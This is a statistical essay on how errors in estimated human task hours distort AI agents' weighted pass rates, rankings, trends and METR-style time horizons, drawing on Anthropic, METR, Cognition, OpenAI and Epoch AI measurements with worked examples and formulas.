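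Anthropic added ten worked examples to the prompt, which lowered Claude's rank correlation by 0.05 and raised its log-scale correlation by 0.02. With 1,000 tickets, each log-scale figure has a standard error of about 0.025, so the rise is too small to mean much. Examples seem most likely to help by showing the model how long this kind of work usually takes and how much the times vary. Neither correlation measures the level or spread of the estimates, so the examples could have made the hours much more realistic without improving either figure.

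### How far to trust the logged hours

Developers may have copied their estimates into the logged hours of JIRA tickets, as they may have in SiP's records. JIRA shows the original estimate next to the logged time, so a developer who can't remember whether a ticket took three hours or five could easily enter the estimate.

Copying raises the developers' correlation without making their estimates any better. Suppose that developers logged exactly the estimated time on a fraction *c* of tickets and the true time on the rest, and that the logarithms of estimated and true times spread equally widely. If *r* is the real correlation between estimates and true times, the measured correlation is

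*c* + (1 − *c*) × *r*

A measured correlation of 0.67 then corresponds to a real one of 0.59 if developers copied their estimates for a fifth of the tickets, and about 0.51 if they copied them for a third. Claude never saw the estimates, so it could not benefit directly from this copying. The developers' real advantage over Claude may therefore be smaller than the published one.

Another problem is that Claude may have been trained on some of the tickets, including their logged hours, because tickets from open-source projects are usually public. This could improve its estimates in this test but would not help with a company's private tickets. The test is still stronger evidence than most of the later checks because it has a large sample and a target that is at least meant to record time.

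### Agreement between prompts and between models

Anthropic also tested whether Claude's estimates depend on the wording of the question. It ran several versions of the prompt on 1,800 conversations each, one asking about an "employee with appropriate skills" and another about a "skilled professional". The estimates from different versions had log-scale correlations of 0.89 to 0.93.

These figures show only that Claude is consistent. If it misjudges how hard database migrations are, it will misjudge them under either wording. Claude's 0.9 is higher than the 0.83 that Grimstad and Jørgensen's consultants reached when they estimated the same tasks a month apart, yet Claude was less accurate than the JIRA developers. If Claude is about as consistent on tickets as on conversations, averaging many of its estimates for each ticket would raise the log-scale correlation with logged hours only from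 0.46 to about 0.49.

Estimates by models from different companies are also strongly correlated. Epoch AI had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each of 7,524 merged pull requests in OpenAI's public Codex repository. The log-scale correlations between pairs of models were 0.95 to 0.98, but on the median pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest.

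Differences in level like these would have little effect on a weighted pass rate, but they directly affect Epoch AI's estimate of how often engineers merged, in a single day, work that would take more than 24 hours unaided. Using the median of the three models' estimates, Epoch AI found that this happened on 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026. It treats the result as an upper bound on the time saved.

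More computation didn't change the estimates much. On 20 randomly chosen pull requests, having the models reason at length changed the median estimate by about 10%. When the models were also given the full code change and tools for reading files, the median further change was zero.

### Checks against engineers' guesses

In February 2026, METR published an experiment with 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. One model shortened the transcripts, and another, GPT-5, estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the context would have needed to produce the successful output. METR checked these estimates against human estimates for 34 transcripts. Four staff members estimated 26 of their own transcripts, and another estimated eight from the resulting pull requests and issues.

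The log-scale correlation was 0.83, and the model's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of the human figures and usually higher. With only 34 items, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is about 0.68 to 0.91, and it should be wider because several transcripts came from the same person.

Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, ran a larger check. Its *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* (2026) describes a model that reads a completed Devin session and estimates how long a human engineer would have taken. The company asked 126 users at its customers to make the same estimate for 258 of their own sessions, used 25 sessions to develop its prompts and tested the model on the other 233. The model's estimates had a log-scale correlation of 0.74 with the users' estimates, and about half were within a factor of two.

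| Estimator | What the estimator could see | Compared with | Items | Log-scale correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JIRA developers | Ticket and codebase | Logged hours | 1,000 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Title and description | Logged hours | 1,000 | 0.46 |
| METR's model | Shortened transcript | Engineers' guesses | 34 | 0.83 |
| Cognition's model | Full session and codebase notes | Users' guesses | 233 | 0.74 |

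METR and Cognition both compare their results with Anthropic's, and Cognition attributes its lead over Claude's 0.46 to the richer information its model sees. That is probably part of the reason, but the estimates are also scored against different things. The first two rows of the table use some kind of measured time, while the last two use a person's guess at how long the work would have taken by hand, made without having done it that way.

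A model's estimates can agree well with users' guesses without agreeing well with real time. The users' guesses might correlate with true time at 0.67, as the JIRA developers' estimates did with logged hours. If the model tracks true time only through what it shares with those guesses, its correlation with true time is its correlation with the guesses, 0.74, times 0.67, or about 0.50. But the two correlations alone allow almost any value from 0 to 1, depending on whether the model picked up the part of the guesses that reflects real effort or the part that doesn't.

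Estimates by people and by models could easily share the same errors. Both may be too high for a long code change that was quick to write, and both may leave out an afternoon lost to a broken test environment. Engineers' memories of AI-assisted work are also a doubtful standard, given the developers' misjudgments in METR's 2025 trial.

Cognition's figure also comes from a vendor assessing its own product. Cognition's *AI should earn its keep* cites the estimator as the basis for a guarantee to fund a customer's usage, up to $10 million, if Devin delivers less engineering value than the customer pays for. High estimates would save Cognition money. The users knew they were talking to Cognition, and those who volunteered may like the product more than most. However, Cognition also chose several conservative rules that lower the estimates. The model estimates the time for an engineer who already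 has the relevant expertise, and if a user supplied a complete plan, it counts only the time to carry it out.

The original model's estimates were about half of what users reported, and Cognition corrected this with a formula fitted to the data. Its test statistics suggest that it fitted the formula to the same 233 sessions. If so, the lack of bias it reports is partly a result of the fitting. The correlation of 0.74 isn't affected, because this kind of correction doesn't change a correlation on a log scale. But METR's model mostly gave higher figures than METR's staff did. Evaluators can't assume that a language model's estimates will be higher or lower than people's, since this seems to vary with the prompt, the material and the people used for comparison.

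### Hours for work the agent failed

These systems measure how much useful work an agent did, so they assign no hours to work it failed. METR instructed its model to count rejected work as zero minutes. Cognition discards a session with pull requests if none were merged, and uses a classifier to remove other unproductive sessions. The totals correspond to the numerator of a weighted pass rate. An evaluator also needs the denominator, which also includes the hours for every item the agent failed.

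For a failed item, the transcript contains no finished work to estimate from. The model has to rely mainly on the request, which is close to the condition in which Claude reached 0.46 on JIRA tickets. In Cognition's tests, estimates were better when they drew on more of the session. On the 129 sessions with line counts, the number of lines changed explained 27% of the variance in the logarithms of the users' estimates. A model that saw only the agent's edits did better, but still worse than one that saw the whole session. An evaluator who used full transcripts for successes and only the requests for failures would therefore weight the two parts of the score with estimates of different quality and possibly different biases.

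A suite of merged pull requests avoids the problem because every item has a finished change, whether or not the agent solves it. Epoch AI's method of estimating hours from the merged change would fit such a suite. But Epoch AI cautions that METR's check doesn't carry over to Epoch AI's figures, because Epoch AI's models read code changes and descriptions instead of full transcripts.

### Success rates by estimated hours

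AI companies already publish results that use estimated hours. In September 2026, OpenAI reported how often its coding agents succeeded at tasks its researchers gave them, grouped by the estimated time a person would need. It studied the outcomes with an "agentic classifier", a model that can work through several steps. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours.

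In the methods appendix to its post, OpenAI doesn't disclose who or what estimated the human time, or whether anyone compared the estimates with timed work or even with the researchers' own guesses. It reports leaving out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If outcomes are harder to determine for long tasks, the remaining long tasks may not be typical.

Errors in the estimates would put many tasks in the wrong group. If the estimates were as noisy as Cognition's, half of which were within a factor of two of the actual time, only about a quarter of the tasks estimated at just under three hours would really take between two and four. The rest would belong in other groups, some several groups away.

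A change in the mix of tasks could account for some of the rise in success rates that OpenAI reported between March and October. OpenAI found that agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving (the software that runs a finished model for its users). Monitoring was among the uses that had grown since January. If a group contained only these two kinds of task, and monitoring grew from 20% of the group to 50%, the success rate would rise from 36% to 52% even if the agents got no better at either kind. The change in OpenAI's mix was surely more complicated, but a longer estimated time doesn't always mean a harder task for an agent.

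Some readers already use these figures to measure how long a task AI can handle. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares OpenAI's data with METR's time horizons and concludes that AI is far less capable on real research work than benchmarks suggest. He also finds that, from June to October, the length of task at which OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart predict.

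Real work is messier than benchmark tasks, so Naam may well be right about the direction. But METR's task lengths come largely from timing people as they work, while nobody outside OpenAI knows how accurate OpenAI's estimates are. If they are too low by half, as Cognition's first estimates were, the tasks are twice as long as estimated and the gap shrinks. If they are too high, as those from METR's model were, the gap is even larger than Naam thinks. A constant error would not affect his comparison of growth rates, as long as OpenAI kept the same estimating method throughout.

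### Anthropic's Economic Index

Anthropic (2026) published a similar analysis in its January Economic Index report, using a million conversations from its Claude.ai chat product and a million customer requests made through its API (programming interface). Claude estimated how long each task would take a person alone and judged whether the task succeeded. Anthropic then averaged the results by type of task, using O*NET, a US government catalogue of the tasks in each occupation.

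For API requests, the success rate fell from around 60% on tasks under an hour to roughly 45% on tasks of five hours or more. The fitted line crosses 50% at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, where users can correct the model and try again, success declined much more slowly, and extending the line would put the 50% point at about 19 hours. Anthropic compares these figures with METR's 50% horizons of 2 hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 5 hours for Opus 4.5. It warns that users choose which tasks to bring to Claude and probably avoid many that they expect Claude to fail.

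Because Claude judges both length and success, it may rate a transcript full of confusion and repeated attempts as both a long task and a failed one, which would make success appear to fall with length more steeply than it does. Anthropic checked its new measures, including the success judgment, against a human researcher's ratings of a small set of transcripts, and describes them as directionally accurate rather than exact. For the time estimates, it relied on its earlier work, including the JIRA test.

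The two reports also differ on the average Claude.ai task, which the 2025 analysis put at 1.4 hours of human work and the January report put at 3.1. Anthropic had made only small changes to the time prompts. However, the earlier analysis used the median within each type of task, which leaves out the long tail, and the later figure may include that tail. The conversations also came from different periods. There is no timed work to compare either figure with, so it's hard to say how much of the difference is real.

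Anthropic also uses estimated hours as weights. For each occupation, it calculates "effective AI coverage", the share of a worker's day that Claude can perform successfully. This is a weighted pass rate for an occupation instead of a task suite, with Claude's success rate on each task weighted by that task's share of the worker's time. Those shares are based on task frequencies from survey data and Claude's estimates of the hours each task takes.

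The weights change the results considerably. Data entry workers have one of the highest effective coverage figures even though Claude's users bring it only two of their nine tasks, because one of the two, reading and entering data from documents, takes up most of their time. Weighting has the opposite effect for microbiologists, because Claude covers half of their tasks but not the most time-consuming one, hands-on work with laboratory equipment. Most people would agree with those two weights without measuring how long the tasks take. For occupations whose time is divided more evenly, the result depends more on the accuracy of Claude's estimates.

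### An index without visible hours

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, introduces a measure of how much of its AI research Claude carries out. It rates work on a scale developed by Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, or "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the measured work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

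The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude researched how people carried out each kind of task and how much AI they used, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. IT之家 doesn't mention hours for the categories, so it's unclear whether the 26% in the title is a share of categories, tasks or working time.

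Weighting categories by hours instead of equally could change the result a lot. If Claude led 100 of the 378 finest categories, it would lead 26% of them, but about 15% of the hours if those categories took half as much working time on average as the others, and about 42% if they took twice as much. The lower figure seems more likely than the higher one, since current agents tend to do better on short tasks. But using hours would again require choosing between time with AI, which shrinks for a category once Claude takes it over, and time without AI, which a person or model would have to estimate.

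The scale can also exaggerate change. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that AI at least collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work in August. At least 64% was therefore at AL3, one step below "leads", and a small improvement in Claude or a slightly more generous rating could move much of it up to "leads". According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that laboratories have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data, and they could compare a sample of the ratings with records of how people and agents did the work.

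## How errors in estimated hours change a weighted pass rate

Errors in estimated hours change a weighted pass rate only when they are correlated with whether the agent passes. Doubling the correct hours for every ticket leaves the score unchanged, but estimates that are right on average can still make the score well off if they are too high for tickets the agent passes and too low for tickets it fails.

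### The covariance formula

Suppose item *i* really takes *t*ᵢ hours, an estimator puts it at *e*ᵢ hours, and the agent's success rate on it is *p*ᵢ. The estimate ratio is *m*ᵢ = *e*ᵢ / *t*ᵢ, so *e*ᵢ = *m*ᵢ*t*ᵢ. The evaluator wants the true score S = Σ *t*ᵢ*p*ᵢ / Σ *t*ᵢ but has only the estimates, and so computes

Ŝ = Σ *m*ᵢ*t*ᵢ*p*ᵢ / Σ *m*ᵢ*t*ᵢ

Let E_t[*x*] be the average of *x* across the suite with each item counted by its true hours, that is, Σ *t*ᵢ*x*ᵢ / Σ *t*ᵢ. The true score is then E_t[*p*]. Dividing the top and bottom of Ŝ by the total true hours gives

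Ŝ = E_t[*mp*] / E_t[*m*]

The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so E_t[*mp*] = E_t[*m*] × S + Cov_t(*m*, *p*). Substituting this and subtracting S leaves

Ŝ − S = Cov_t(*m*, *p*) / E_t[*m*]

A uniform bias cancels because a constant *m* has zero covariance with anything. If the estimates run high on work the agent completes and low on work it fails, the covariance is positive and the score is too high. If they run low on work the agent completes, the score is too low.

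A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, so the error also equals the correlation between *m* and *p*, times the standard deviation of *m* divided by its mean, times the standard deviation of *p*. Survey statisticians use a similar breakdown for sampling weights. *Generalizing the Network Scale-Up Method* (2014), a paper on estimating the size of hidden populations, finds that wrong weights do less harm when the errors vary little between people and are unrelated to the quantity being measured. The average error also matters in that setting, but it cancels in a pass rate because the same weights appear in the numerator and the denominator.

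The same result can be written in terms of odds. If M₁ is the average estimate ratio over the hours the agent completes and M₀ the average over the hours it fails, then

Ŝ / (1 − Ŝ) = S / (1 − S) × M₁ / M₀

If every estimate is within a factor of 1.5 of the true hours, the errors can change the ratio of passed hours to failed hours by at most a factor of 2.25. A true weighted pass rate of 39% could therefore come out anywhere from 22% to 59%. It would reach 59% only if every passed task were overestimated by a factor of 1.5 and every failed task underestimated by the same factor, and 22% only if the reverse were true.

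### Errors that follow size

In the twenty-item suite, the agent completes items that account for 39% of the hours. Suppose the estimator overestimates the short items and underestimates the long ones, a strong form of the size effect.

| Items | True hours each | Estimated hours each | Estimate ratio | Success rate | Estimated total | Estimated hours completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 90% | 15 | 13.5 |
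| 8 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 60% | 32 | 19.2 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 10% | 20 | 2 |
| 20 | | | | | 67 | 34.7 |

The score rises to 34.7 / 67, or 52%, although the agent's results are the same. The error is the covariance divided by the average ratio, 0.102 / 0.817 = 0.125. The correlation between *m* and *p* is 0.99 because both fall steadily as tasks get longer, so nearly all of the spread in the estimates becomes error in the score.

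The actual size effects for tickets are probably milder than this. Compression can be modeled by making estimated hours proportional to *t*^*g*, where *g* = 1 means no compression.

| Power *g* | Estimate for a 20-hour item, relative to a 1-hour item | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 39% |
| 0.96 | 17.7 | 41% |
| 0.8 | 11 | 46% |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 56% |
| 0 | 1 | 70% |

The slight compression inferred earlier from SiP's tickets, a factor of 1.2 over a hundredfold range, corresponds to *g* = 0.96 and moves the score by only about one point. At *g* = 0 every item gets the same estimate, so the score equals the unweighted pass rate. Compressed estimates therefore move a weighted score toward the unweighted pass rate.

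Estimated hours can also be too low. Annotators sorted the SWE-bench Verified issues into four time ranges, and METR timed people on six of those issues for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Four issues from the "under 15 minutes" range took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Their geometric mean is 32.9 minutes, about eight times the 3.9 minutes METR had assigned to that range. Two issues from the one-to-four-hour range averaged 131.6 minutes, close to the assigned 120.

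With METR's assigned values, the 194 shortest issues carry 5% of the weight in the 500-issue set. With the timed values, they carry 30%. An agent that solved 90% of the shortest issues, 70% of the next range, 40% of the one-to-four-hour issues and none of the longest would score 54% on the assigned hours and 63% on the corrected ones. METR did not time the 15-minute-to-one-hour range, so the corrected score still counts those issues as 30 minutes each, which is almost certainly too low if supposedly easier issues take 33. Counting them as 66 minutes raises the corrected score to 65%. The timed values come from only six issues, and the people METR timed were contractors who didn't know the projects, while the annotators had in mind an engineer with a few hours' familiarity. Still, it is clear enough that the correction raises this agent's score. If the annotators' engineer is the reference,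 some of the gap between assigned and timed hours isn't an estimation error, but if the contractors are, the assigned hours understate what the agent can do.

### Errors that follow the kind of work

Estimates can also run low for a whole type of work. This is likely for debugging, where the time needed to find the cause is hard to predict, and for research code, where the first approach often fails. The table shows a 200-hour suite with 100 hours of feature work, 60 hours of debugging and 40 hours of research code. The agent succeeds on 50% of the feature work, 80% of the debugging and 20% of the research code.

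| Estimates | Hours completed | Total hours | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 106 | 200 | 53% |
| Debugging at half its true hours | 82 | 170 | 48% |
| Research code at half its true hours | 102 | 180 | 57% |
| Both at half their true hours | 78 | 150 | 52% |

Underestimating debugging lowers this agent's score because the agent is good at debugging, but the same mistake would raise the score of an agent that is weak at it. When the estimator misestimates both types of work, the errors nearly cancel, but only because this agent is strong at one type and weak at the other. An evaluator who knows that a team underestimates debugging therefore needs the agent's results by type of work to tell whether the score is too high or too low.

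The same cause can make people underestimate a ticket and make an agent fail it. METR rated its longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the environment changes during the task or the scoring criteria are hidden. Models did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length would predict. A ticket's description often leaves out these factors, so an estimator may well guess too few hours. The failed work then gets too little weight, and the score comes out too high even if there is no size effect. METR cautions that people chose the 16 factors partly because they expected them to trouble current models, so the link between messiness and failure may be weaker for a less selected list.

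One small METR experiment used a task that required finding a fact in a folder of research papers. When METR randomized the file and folder names and made the prompt vaguer, people needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 model rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the report's name as the prompt gave it, found nothing because the file spelled it differently, and guessed. An estimator who gave both versions 24 minutes would calculate o1's weighted score on the pair as 42%, instead of the 45% that the measured times give.

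Estimates that are right on average for every group of similar-looking tickets can still give a misleading pass rate. Suppose the eight 4-hour items in the running example all look alike, but four take 2 hours and four take 6. The estimator gives each one 4 hours, which is the correct average. The agent succeeds on 80% of the quick ones and 40% of the slow ones, which still averages 60%, so the evaluator reports 39%, as before. In true hours, the agent completes 6.4 of the 8 quick hours and 9.6 of the 24 slow ones, so the real score is 29 / 82, or 35%. The estimator couldn't see what made the slow tickets slow, but it also made them harder for the agent. This is probably common, and it always pushes the score up, because tickets with hidden difficulties get too little weight.

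### Pure noise

Even errors with no connection to the agent's results move the score, because a suite is finite. Errors that are independent of *p* on average will still happen to line up with it somewhat in any one set of estimates. If the ratios *m*ᵢ are independent draws from one distribution, the standard deviation of the score is, to a first approximation,

SD(Ŝ) ≈ CV(*m*) × √( Σ *w*ᵢ² (*p*ᵢ − S)² )

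where *w*ᵢ is item *i*'s share of the true hours and CV(*m*) is the standard deviation of *m* divided by its mean. The formula comes from treating the score as a ratio of two sums and ignoring all but the largest terms, as the statistician Cochran did. *Statistical uncertainties of the v_n{2k} harmonics from Q-cumulants* (2021), a physics paper that adopts Cochran's approximation, quotes a 1995 remark by Gatz and Smith that no generally applicable standard error for a weighted mean is easy to derive. Such formulas therefore need checking wherever the noise is large.

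The noise in estimated hours is large. METR put the spread (σ) of its researchers' estimates at 1.05 on a log scale, a factor of nearly 3. For a lognormal distribution, CV(*m*) = √(exp(σ²) − 1), which gives 1.42 here. In the twenty-item suite, the square root in the formula comes to 0.107, so the weighted pass rate has a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. The two 20-hour items account for 89% of the variance.

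The approximation is too crude for errors this large. It assumes that the score moves in proportion to each error, so overestimating both long items by a factor of four would lower the score by 43 points, from 39% to below zero. The actual score would be 22%, because an item's share of the weight can't exceed 100%. Integrating numerically over all possible errors gives smaller figures than the approximation, and a simulation would converge on the same figures with unlimited draws.

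| Suite | SD, first-order formula | SD, numerical integration | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 items (the example) | 15.1 points | 10.5 points | 42.5% |
| 200 items (the example ten times over) | 4.8 points | 4.4 points | 39.8% |

Ten points is still a large error, since an evaluator using this suite and these estimates could easily report 30% or 50% for an agent whose true score is 39%.

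Noise also raises the average score by about three points in the small suite, even though it isn't biased toward any particular item. Lognormal errors are skewed, so the 18 shorter items usually include one or two very high estimates, while the two long items usually include none. The long items therefore tend to get slightly too little weight, which raises the score because the agent fails most of them. In the larger suite, with twenty long items, the shift is only half a point.

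The standard deviation of the error falls with the square root of the number of items, so a suite of 2,000 similar items would have an error of about 1.5 points. Adding short items to a suite that contains two long ones reduces the error less, because most of it comes from the long ones. Running the agent more times doesn't reduce it, because the evaluator has only one set of estimates and the same error returns on every run. The results can therefore look very stable while being wrong.

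A suite is also only a sample of the work an evaluator cares about, and noisy weights make that sample less informative. According to *Analyzing cellwise weighted data* (2022), random weights multiply the variance of an average by a factor that rises with the weights' coefficient of variation (CV). For items of equal length, the factor is 1 + CV², or 3.0 at a spread of 1.05. A hundred such items with noisy weights would estimate the agent's success rate on similar work about as precisely as 33 equally weighted items.

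### Comparing two agents

Evaluators more often want to know which of two agents is better than the exact score of either. When they use the same estimates for both, the error in the gap between agents A and B is

Cov_t(*m*, *p*_A − *p*_B) / E_t[*m*]

Errors in estimated hours can change the order of two agents only if they fall on tasks where the agents' results differ. If both agents do equally well on a task, an error in its weight changes the total hours but not the difference in completed hours, so it rescales the gap between their weighted pass rates without changing which agent is ahead.

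The table gives three agents' weighted pass rates on the twenty-item suite, first with the true hours as weights and then with the compressed estimates of 1.5, 4 and 10 hours.

| Agent | 1-hour items | 4-hour items | 20-hour items | Score, true hours | Score, estimated hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 10% | 39.3% | 51.8% |
| B | 95% | 70% | 20% | 48.7% | 60.7% |
| C | 70% | 50% | 30% | 42.7% | 48.5% |

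Weighting by estimated hours overstates the pass rates of both A and B by about 12 points, but the gap between them hardly changes, from 9.4 points to 8.9. B is somewhat better than A at every length, so shifting weight between lengths barely affects the gap. C leads A by 3.4 points on true hours but trails it by 3.3 on estimated hours, because C's advantage is all in the long items, whose hours the estimates understate. A ranking can flip when two agents have similar weighted pass rates but do well on items of different lengths.

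The same pattern holds for random errors. By the first-order formula, errors with a spread of 1.05 would give the gap between A and B a standard deviation of only 0.4 points. The standard deviation for the gap between A and C would be about 9 points, well over twice the true gap, though the formula overstates it at this noise level.

Most real pairs of agents probably lie somewhere between these two cases. METR found that the success rates of different models across its tasks correlated at about 0.73. If two agents' success rates vary equally widely and correlate at that level, noise in the hours affects the gap between their scores about three-quarters as much as it affects either score. At a correlation of 0.5, it would affect the gap as much as either score. Thomas Kwa, one of the lead researchers on METR's time horizon work, says that the error bars on time horizons are "a bit smaller"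 for comparisons between models than for single models.

Evidence from other benchmarks suggests that the top of a ranking is fairly robust to changes in weights. *SQBench* (2026) scores models on 220 work tasks in three levels, each weighted differently. Kimi K3 also came first under four other sets of weights. With equal weights for the three levels, the rank correlation with the original order was 0.976, and nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten, though positions in the middle of the table changed. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) studies a more drastic change, dropping most of the tasks. It argues that rankings survive as long as the score on the remaining tasks rises roughly in step with the full score, even though the scores themselves can be quite wrong. Tasks that nearly all agents pass, or nearly all fail, have little effect on the order.

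Estimation errors are riskier when they shift weight between types of work. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports that 29.5% of model pairs rank in the opposite order on science questions and on art and sports questions. Those aren't engineering tasks, but underestimating the hours for one type of ticket similarly shifts weight to the other types.

Tasks in the office benchmark by Zhou and colleagues can plausibly be weighted by hours or by price. Qwen3.7-Plus comes first and Kimi K2.6 second either way. MiniMax M3 rose to third when tasks were weighted by hours but comes last when they are weighted by price, so the long tasks are apparently not always expensive. Anyone choosing between the two leaders could use either set of weights, but anyone making a claim about MiniMax M3 would need to state which set they used.

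Errors in estimated hours can cancel in a comparison between agents, but only if every agent's score uses the same estimates. If someone re-estimates the suite between testing an old model and a new one, part of the apparent progress may come from the new estimates.

### Trends over time

A series of models from the same developer is a special case of comparing agents, and an awkward one, because newer models mostly gain on longer tasks. The measured gain from one model to the next is

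measured gain = true gain × (average *m* over the newly completed hours) / (average *m* over the whole suite)

This assumes that the new model does at least as well as the old one on every item. The next table shows results for four generations of an agent on the twenty-item suite, again using both true hours and the compressed estimates.

| Generation | 1-hour items | 4-hour items | 20-hour items | Score, true hours | Gain | Score, estimated hours | Gain |
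|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 0% | 10.0% | | 16.0% | |
| 2 | 90% | 60% | 10% | 39.3% | 29.3 | 51.8% | 35.8 |
| 3 | 100% | 90% | 50% | 71.7% | 32.4 | 80.3% | 28.5 |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 95.1% | 23.4 | 97.0% | 16.7 |

When measured in true hours, progress speeds up between the second and third generations, before the suite starts to run out of unsolved work, but when measured in estimated hours it slows down from the start. The compressed estimates give too much weight to the early gains, which include many short items, and too little to the later ones. Someone reading only the last two columns would conclude that the developer was running into diminishing returns. With errors in the opposite direction, like those in the SWE-bench Verified ranges, gains on short items would count for too little and later progress would look faster than it was.

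Two similar agents can be compared safely because the overstatement is about the same for both, but over a long trend the distortion changes as the agents improve. At any one time, it depends mostly on the few items at the edge of what current models can do. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of METR's time horizon chart, points out that frontier progress in 2025 took place between horizons of one and four hours, where METR had only 14 tasks. Kwa reports a related worry from his colleague Tom Cunningham that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025, because most of its longer tasks have no timed completions and the estimates for them could be consistently too high or too low.

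### When success doesn't depend on size

A size effect distorts the weighted pass rate only if success falls with task size, and on at least one software benchmark it apparently doesn't. Kwa writes that OpenAI found no correlation between a task's price and a model's success on SWE-Lancer, a set of real freelance jobs with their payouts. He expected price to be a decent stand-in for engineer hours and says he still doesn't know why it doesn't track difficulty. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), an earlier post in which he examined other benchmarks, reports the narrower result that o1's performance was not significantly correlated with a task's price range. That surprised METR, because the skills seem close to those in other software benchmarks where length does matter.

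If success is unrelated to task size, the weighted pass rate equals the plain one, apart from chance, so no hour estimates are needed to correct the score. Compressing or stretching the estimated hours does no harm, because errors that depend only on size are then also unrelated to success. Errors that vary by type of work can still shift the weighted score, and noise still adds scatter, so the plain pass rate is the better estimate of the same quantity. METR suggests tracking either the unweighted average on SWE-Lancer or the share of the total payout that a model earns. The two should be close if price and success are unrelated, so comparing them is a simple way to check this. The share earned is still a measure of performance, as *Work Agents* notes of weighted scores in general, and doesn't show what a company would gain by using the model.

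A weak relationship between task length and success also limits how far bad weights can move the score. Whatever the weights, a weighted pass rate must lie between the agent's lowest and highest success rates on any group of items. In an example from METR's post, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If those were the extremes, the weighted score would have to fall within that 14-point range. In the twenty-item suite, the range is 80 points wide.

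In SWE-Lancer, price is a noisy measure of hours because clients set it for many reasons, and that noise weakens its correlation with success. Hours could therefore predict success on freelance work even though price doesn't appear to. If hours correlated with success at −0.3 and price with hours at 0.4, and the rest of the variation in price were unrelated to success, price would correlate with success at only −0.12, which would be easy to miss in one model's results grouped by price range. The lack of correlation is some reassurance that errors that follow price won't change a price-weighted pass rate much, but it is much less reassuring for a suite weighted by estimated hours, where agents usually fail more of the long tasks.

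## How errors in task length change a time horizon

If an evaluator records every task at twice its real length, a weighted pass rate stays the same, but a time horizon doubles. Random errors in the recorded lengths mostly add scatter to a pass rate, but they bias a time horizon in one direction. Researchers disagree about how much these errors have biased the horizons of the strongest agents.

### The model behind the horizon

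METR has each AI agent attempt about 230 tasks, typically eight times each, and scores every attempt as a pass or a fail. It then fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from *t*, the time the task takes a human:

success rate = logistic(β × (log *h* − log *t*)), where logistic(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

This simplifies to 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where *h* and β are fitted separately for each agent. A task of length *h* has a predicted success rate of 50%, so *h* is the 50% horizon. β sets how steeply predicted success falls with length. At β = 1, the predicted success rate is two-thirds on tasks half as long as *h* and one-third on tasks twice as long.

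Solving for the length at which the agent succeeds at rate *p* gives

horizon at rate *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

For an 80% success rate, the term in brackets is 1/4, so at β = 1 the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. A flatter curve widens the gap. In METR's March 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon is just under 12 hours and the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.59.

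The tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks, and METR gives each task in a large family less weight. To get confidence intervals, it refits the curve many times on random resamples of the families, tasks and attempts. Each refit treats the human times as exact, so the published intervals don't account for any error in those times.

### How a task gets its length

For most tasks, METR pays skilled contractors to attempt the task, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If nobody tried the task or nobody succeeded, a researcher estimates the length, sometimes after consulting an expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its results, adds that some lengths come from quality-assurance tests of the tasks.

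In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, 21 of 169 tasks (12%) had only an estimated length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's current suite of 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and report that 29%, or about 66, use an expert's estimate. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that these are disproportionately the long tasks.

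METR measured the noise in timed and estimated task lengths by comparing different people's successful times on the same task, and by comparing estimates with timed completions where a task had both. About 80% of individual timed attempts fell within a factor of 3 of the task's true length, and about 80% of estimates fell within a factor of 4. That is a σ of 0.78 for one timed attempt, compared with the 1.05 used for an estimate in the previous section. Averaging four successful attempts reduces the noise to 0.39, a factor of about 1.5, while the noise in an estimate stays at a factor of nearly 3.

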